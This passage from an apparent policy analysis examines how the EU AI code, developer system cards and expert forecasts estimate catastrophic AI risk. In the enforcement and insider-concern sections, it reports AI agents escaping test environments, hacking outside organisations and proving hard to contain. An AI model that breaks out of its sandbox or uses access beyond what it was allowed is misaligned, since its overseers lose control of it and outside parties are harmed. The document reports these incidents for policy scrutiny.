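4. **Compare them with acceptance criteria.** The company writes and justifies these criteria itself, and has to leave a safety margin.
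5. **Decide.** If the risks are unacceptable, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards as needed, and then repeat the assessment.

A company has to take the risk estimate into account when deciding whether a model is acceptable, but the code sets no probability above which a model becomes unacceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the company has to define levels of risk, called tiers, in terms of what the model can do. It may add risk estimates to these definitions but does not have to. It could therefore base its decision mostly on, for example, whether the model can complete an attack on a simulated network.

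A little-noticed rule could help the AI Office find out which companies forecast well. It requires each company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If ten companies did this for the four compulsory risks, the AI Office would have 40 forecasts and could score many of them within a few years. It would have to interpret the scores carefully, because a company partly controls when it reaches a tier, and someone who can predict a model's abilities may still be poor at predicting attacks.

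The safety margin must also reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the closest the code comes to requiring calibration. A company whose past assessments were too optimistic should leave a wider margin, but the code does not say how much wider or require anyone to record how accurate assessments turn out to be.

### Words or numbers

Samwald and colleagues write that risk estimates under the code "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A company can give a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical". It can also combine "unlikely" with "high" impact in a matrix, or use ranges of percentages and euros.

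Compared with a full risk estimate, the code's requirements have several gaps:

| Part of the estimate | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | yes, in "appropriate" detail |
| Probability | yes, in numbers or words |
| Severity | yes, in numbers or words |
| Period | not mentioned in the rule on estimates |
| Uncertainty | an explanation of uncertainties about the model's use, and a safety margin, but no range around the estimate |
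| Comparison | the model with its safeguards against the model at full ability; comparison with rival models is optional |

The last row would have mattered in the dispute over Fable 5. The code would have required Anthropic to compare the model's full ability with what its safeguards let through, but not to compare the model with GPT-5.5 or other available models.

A risk matrix can be imprecise even when it uses numbers. If one cell covers probabilities of 1% to 10% and damage of €100 million to €1 billion, the expected loss in that cell can be anything from €1 million to €100 million. A matrix that uses words may be even less precise, because one company could use "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 20%, and the AI Office would have no way to compare their reports.

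Risk ratings expressed in words are also hard to combine, although the code requires companies to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. If four independent risks each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster within a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. A company can't do a similar calculation for four risks it has labelled "moderate".

There is a reasonable case for allowing companies to estimate risk in words. For some risks, such as a novice using AI to make a biological weapon, there are so few past cases that a precise percentage could give officials false confidence. The rule also lets a company report what it knows without inventing a figure. But an analyst who writes "unlikely" has some range in mind and could easily write it down. The drafters could have allowed verbal estimates and still required companies to say which probabilities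 each word covers.

### "State of the art" without a method

The code requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimating risk. Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best. So a company has to do better than the industry's accepted standard, but the code does not name a method that would qualify.

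Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no consensus on the state of the art in risk modeling. Candidates include numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually list in advance the ways a system might fail. But a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so the older methods need a lot of adaptation.

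Some of these researchers have a professional stake in the answer. Anna Katariina Wisakanto, one of the paper's authors, also led the work on a method the paper calls "robust and defensible". Regulators who demanded more formal risk modelling would create work for people who do it. But the claim that there is no consensus is easy to believe, since the paper compares two rival proposals and leaves its own list of questions open.

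An open standard can improve without a new round of drafting. Any method the experts had written into the code in July 2025 might already look dated. But under an open standard, a company that labels a risk "moderate" after a staff discussion and a company that runs thousands of simulations can both say they followed the code. The first would have the weaker case, because the AI Office can ask it to justify calling its method state of the art. Without a reference method, though, that argument could go on for a long time. The AI Office could shorten it by publishing worked examples of what it would accept.

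### Who checks the estimate

The developer estimates the risk of its own model, which it has a financial interest in selling. To limit this conflict of interest within the company, the code recommends giving risk assessment to a senior executive who is not also in charge of research or products. That executive still works for the company and may own shares in it.

The AI Office provides the first outside check. By the time a model goes on sale, the company has to give the Office a report with its risk estimates, its reasons for going ahead, all the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test. The company may remove only what national security law requires. The Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

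The Office would need many skilled people to check these reports. In July 2025 the nine drafters called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the whole Act, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few of them, and that constant urgent deadlines left nobody time to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended recruiting as Britain's AISI does, because it pays technical specialists more and approaches them directly. The drafters had a reason to ask for more staff, since they wanted their code to succeed, but they had also just spent nine months working with the Office.

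The second check is outside evaluators, who must not depend on the developer financially or take orders from it. But the developer chooses them, and can go ahead without them if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

The evaluators test the model, but the code does not require them to check the risk estimate or to know how to check it. It requires expertise in the particular danger, such as cyberattacks, and experience in testing models. An evaluator could therefore confirm that a model can break into a simulated network, while nobody outside the company examines the assumed number of attackers or the cost of a successful attack.

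After a model is released, the code gives outside evaluators some protections that AISI lacks. Developers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not retaliate against an evaluator who follows the rules on responsible disclosure, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. An exemption for models no riskier than one already assessed applies here too.

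### The scientific panel

The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Article 68 requires the Commission to choose members who have current scientific or technical expertise in AI, are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and can work carefully and objectively. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must have a system for managing conflicts of interest. These rules require more public disclosure than those for part-time US advisers, who usually file financial disclosures confidentially.

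The article does not mention former employees of AI companies or set a waiting period for them. A strict reading of independence would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, which is the problem the US government faced with Collin Burns. A loose reading would admit affiliated experts, though their declarations would at least show the public their ties.

Risk analysis is not a separate qualification under Article 68. Someone who studies how to estimate the risks of AI could qualify, but a reactor safety analyst or an actuary would also have to show expertise in AI. An AI researcher who had never estimated a probability would not have to show expertise in risk analysis. The panel could easily end up with many members who can judge a capability test and few who can judge a risk estimate.

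The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel cannot fine companies or order them to do anything.

### Enforcement since August 2026

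The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of these powers. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

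Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

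Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research activities, and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code partly supports this view, because its signatories commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a court could decide that the Act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market.

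If the Commission does investigate, it could ask each company what probability it had given to an escape before the tests began. Suppose both had said 1% a year. If the two risks were independent, the chance of an escape at both companies in the same year would be one in 10,000, so the Commission would have good reason to doubt at least one of the estimates, or the assumption that the risks were independent. If both had written "unlikely", the Commission would find it much harder to show that either was wrong.

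## What developers report about the risk of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model. This is a long document on what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and how the company has tried to make it safe. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together. In these documents, the companies mostly state their conclusions in words, which the EU code allows for describing risk, although the tests behind them produce many numbers.

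### From virus tests to "low"

Biological weapons are a useful example because Anthropic explains most of its reasoning about them. It uses two capability thresholds, and a model that meets either one calls for stronger safeguards. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

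Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, contains these steps:

| Step | Result | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks on obtaining a dangerous virus | 0.81 and 0.87 (above 0.80 counts as notable) | measured |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 (experts averaged 0.221) | measured |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | median of 2 in biology | judged |
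| CB-1 | treated as met | judged |
| CB-2 | not met | judged |
| Catastrophic risk from known weapons, with safeguards | "low, but still not negligible" | judged |

The card's biology chapter gives no probability, period or number of deaths.

The virology scores are real measurements, but they do not measure risk, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that someone following the model's plan would have an 87% chance of obtaining a virus. Anthropic doubts one of its older tests, on designing DNA that gets past gene suppliers' screening, because a design can pass without working biologically. The company intends to drop the test.

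Experts then worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Such wide disagreement suggests that ratings can depend as much on which experts are chosen as on which model they test.

Another exercise came closer to testing CB-2. Five teams, each with a biologist and help from specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two teams had experts in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. This suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. However, the experts caught technical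 problems that the model missed, and a plant pathologist is not usually one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic concluded that CB-2 did not apply to the model, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas, misjudged which plans were practical and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. These reasons are sensible, but the testers mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, so their tests may have understated what the final model can do.

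Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's card on a similar exercise, in which graders estimated that repeating the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so the model made them roughly seven times as fast. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards closely, agreed that the model did not meet CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. Without a stated threshold, a company can keep describing each gain as modest until the total is large.

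### How much "low" can cover

As an invented example, suppose ten groups with basic training try to make a deadly pathogen each year. Each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI and a one-in-1,000 chance with an unrestricted model. If the model's safeguards keep nine of the groups from getting that help, the model adds about 0.09 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack. If they stop only five, it adds about 0.45 points.

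Either figure could fit the description "low, but still not negligible". If an attack would kill a million people, the first figure means about 900 extra expected deaths a year and the second about 4,500. Anthropic's tests are relevant to how much the model helps and how strong the safeguards are, but not to how many groups attempt an attack.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these levels, High in biology roughly means that a model could help novices make known weapons, and Critical that it could help experts make new ones or do the whole job itself. The April 2025 version of the framework put the size of harm at thousands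 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no likelihood for such harm.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new biology tests. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate the probability that each experiment would support a hypothesis. OpenAI can compare those probabilities with the results. It could similarly ask its staff for checkable forecasts, such as how often users will get past its biology filters in the next six months.

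SecureBio, an outside biosecurity nonprofit, tested the model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. Eighteen days was probably too short to find out whether novices do better in a real laboratory with the model's help.

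### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help someone cause biological harm.

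OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to hacking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI said then that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, then rated Astra Critical outright. OpenAI released the model widely the same day, with stronger safeguards, so even the top rating does not necessarily stop a release.

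It is reasonable to add safeguards when a company cannot rule out a risk, since an unnecessary filter annoys biologists and a missing one could get people killed. But "cannot rule out" is nearly useless as a description of risk, because a company can truthfully say it about something with a 2% chance or a 90% chance. This approach also gives companies less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic notes in the Mythos 5.1 card that once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A government would still want to know, because safeguards can fail and another developer may release an equally capable model without any.

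Anthropic also sets the burden of proof differently for each of its thresholds. It assumes that a model meets CB-1 unless it can show otherwise, but treats a model as below CB-2 if it finds serious weaknesses, even if it is unsure. In June 2026, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. If Anthropic had needed to rule out CB-2, as it does with CB-1, it might well have been unable to. It still restricted the model's help with advanced biology.

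By August, Anthropic had also reworded the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered models that can "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might meet the old threshold but did not meet the new one. One argument for the change is that almost any good research tool helps significantly. But Anthropic made the change around the time its models were reaching the old threshold, and an official who read only that Mythos was below the threshold would not have known it had changed.

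### Why a company might prefer words

Besides the shortage of past cases, a good reason for developers to describe risk in words rather than numbers is that a threshold gives engineers a clear instruction to switch on a particular safeguard if the model can do a particular task. A more self-interested reason is that victims' lawyers could use a published risk of 0.09% to argue that the company knew about the danger.

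Anthropic uses a number in its threshold for another danger, the automation of AI research. One sign that a model has crossed this threshold is that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated days before the Mythos 5.2 card came out that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to three. Mowshowitz strongly objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders could see how close the call was because the threshold included a number, which CB-2 does not.

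In February, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be very low, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. By August, Anthropic called that risk "low". It also raised its rating for misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during hacking tests. Because these ratings are given in words rather than numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much either risk had grown.

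Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with four claims, each graded only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but these all come from Anthropic's experience with its own models and training methods, so one mistake could affect them all. Because the report gives these grades in words rather than numbers, readers can't tell how much independence the company assumed.

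An outside review could have tested that assumption. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request one but did not. He also praises Anthropic's report for covering both the total risk from the company's models and the marginal risk, given that other developers exist.

### What developers stand to gain or lose

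Competition leaves developers little time to question whether their models are safe. Anthropic launched new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026, and OpenAI on 3 September and 17 November. Anthropic's November models were cheaper than the ones they replaced, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At this pace, if a developer spends an extra month on tests, a rival may release a better model first.

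Safeguards also inconvenience customers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could offer the model for other work. In August it cut these blocks by about 85% but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Many of the blocked questions were harmless, so the change probably helped most users. But officials cannot tell from the 85% figure how many dangerous questions now get through.

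Developers that sell shares and commit to large spending have more to lose financially from reporting that their models are dangerous. Fortune reported in November, based on Anthropic's securities filing, that the company had about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company in this position needs to keep selling new models, and finding that the next one is too dangerous to release would threaten its finances as well as its share price.

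Limited liability weakens owners' incentive to prevent the largest harms, because they cannot lose more than their company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $10 billion a year to society but at most $1 billion to the owners, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it. The problem is much smaller for harms the company could easily pay for, such as a hospital shutdown.

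Founders may also be too optimistic without intending to mislead anyone. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). 81% put their chance of success at 70% or better, and a third thought success was certain. The survey was about business prospects, not catastrophes, but someone who doubted that a company could handle dangerous AI would be less likely to found an AI company.

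Other incentives favour caution. An attack traced to a company's model would badly damage its reputation with valuable customers such as hospitals, banks and governments. Researchers who care about safety can leave a careless company for a competitor. Seeming uniquely responsible also helps a company recruit and gives officials a reason to trust it over its rivals. However, this last incentive rewards visible caution, such as publishing a long system card, more than caution that outsiders don't see.

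### Do developers exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Some critics say developers exaggerate the risks of their models to sell them or to win rules that suit them. The sales motive is plausible, but the best-known warning, about the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether that ability had been overhyped and found it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. This confirms that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but not that it would cause many more attacks.

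The claim that developers warn about risk to win rules that burden smaller competitors is weaker. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, but the law spares smaller competitors its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers also disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

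There is better evidence that developers play down the risk of products they are selling. Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreaks minor although Britain's testers had more worrying results, and METR found the "very low" risk rating poorly supported. But Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in August, which a company determined to hide problems would have tried to avoid.

These findings are consistent if developers benefit from persuading people that AI in general is dangerous but their own AI is safe. Officials should therefore be more sceptical of a developer's reassurance about its product than of its warning about what a model can do. Outsiders can often test the warning, but the reassurance usually depends on safeguards and monitoring that only the company can fully examine.

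### Employees who doubt their strongest models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

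OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

The account is still hard to weigh. "Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But employees who own shares would lose money if their company could not release its best models, so they have little financial reason to invent the problem. The companies could settle part of the question with an inexpensive, anonymous survey asking staff who work on these models to estimate the probability of a few defined harms. Officials would learn more from the results than from the phrase "many employees", even if the answers varied widely.

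The published reports do not necessarily contradict these employees. Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July. Companies publish system cards when they release a model, so a company's most dangerous model may have no public system card.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to some unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and legislators amended it to more closely match California's law before it was due to take effect.

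| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | since 1 January 2026 | due on 1 January 2027 |
| Serious incidents | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblowers | no retaliation against staff who work on these risks; large developers need an anonymous reporting channel | no section of its own, so staff rely on general labour law |
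| Probability of harm | not required | not required |

The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a violation would probably hurt more. SB 53's whistleblower rules could also matter more than its fines, since they protect an employee who reasonably believes the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But the main protection is for employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not be covered.

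SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, along with summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It attaches no probability to "foreseeable and material", so a company can comply by using the kind of reasoning in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both SB 53 and the EU code.

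SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor could compare a published estimate of 0.1% a year with the company's internal forecasts, but would find it much harder to show that describing the risk as "low" was false. The rule may therefore give companies another reason to avoid numbers, unless legislators require companies to publish numerical estimates and protect honest ones that turn out to be wrong.

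## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

Developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words, but several groups of researchers have asked experts for probabilities. The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, was 0.38%.

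### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers, had first identified superforecasters in contests funded by IARPA, Jason Matheny's old agency. The questions in those contests were mostly about political and economic events in the near future, so success in them is weak evidence that the same people can forecast AI in 2100.

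The tournament had 59 questions. Participants first answered alone, then discussed their answers within their own group, and later worked with the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The paper treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes.

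Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposed an alternative called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The tournament used this method for its long-range questions. It also paid for persuasive arguments and for correct forecasts of smaller events that might lead to extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

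Reciprocal scoring works if the best way to guess other people's answers is to study the evidence. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there is too little evidence to study, and that future participants may start from the first tournament's published medians.

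Forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, and a quarter gave close to zero. The organisers paid people to persuade one another, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

Some of the gap between the groups probably comes from who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Also, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in global catastrophe. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which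 suggests that their answers reflected both what they knew about AI and a general view of how dangerous the world is.

The wording of a question can matter even more. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but even a far smaller effect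 would still change their estimates substantially.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was either 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

### How the forecasts have scored so far

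By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's forecasts, counting each date within a question separately. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025):

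| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023.

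The experts' 3% may deserve more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the superforecasters' low figure depended partly on an expectation of slow progress. They more than quadrupled their estimate when asked to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Someone who expected slow progress in 2022 and has since watched AI advance much faster should probably have raised their estimate.

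But the experts also made errors, such as being too optimistic about green technology, and across all 38 forecasts the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

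The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and estimates of extinction risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which may help, though a forecaster who predicts benchmark scores correctly can still be wrong about whether a very capable AI would kill anyone.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

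Newer studies cover smaller disasters and how AI would change their probability, which makes them more useful to a government. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

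This forecast is nearly a full risk estimate in form, since it specifies a harm, a period, and probabilities with and without a particular AI ability. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

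Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the risk had risen fivefold, though an expert who learned that AI had passed the test five years early might reasonably decide that the test was a worse guide to danger than it had seemed.

The institute's largest current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each person's own uncertainty. In 2025 most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Forecasters have often underestimated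 AI, so the gap does not show that the leaders were exaggerating.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June. The main one concerned an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
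|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. An official could not read the difference between the columns as the benefit of slowing AI down, because a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too, such as in how much governments regulate. The forecasts include the effects of those differences.

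The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Experts and superforecasters had differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction in 2022, but they nearly agreed on this smaller disaster. Their agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible, although both groups could be wrong.

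Outsiders can check some of this work, which they could hardly do with a confidential company briefing. After publishing *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute revised both the report and the announcement because of an error connected with the framing of a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. After discussing the error with the institute, titotal published a full explanation of it.

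### The 2026 Delphi study

The most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

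The researchers invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let anyone nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Participants chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

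For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately did not specify these efforts, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

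These are some of the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

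Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

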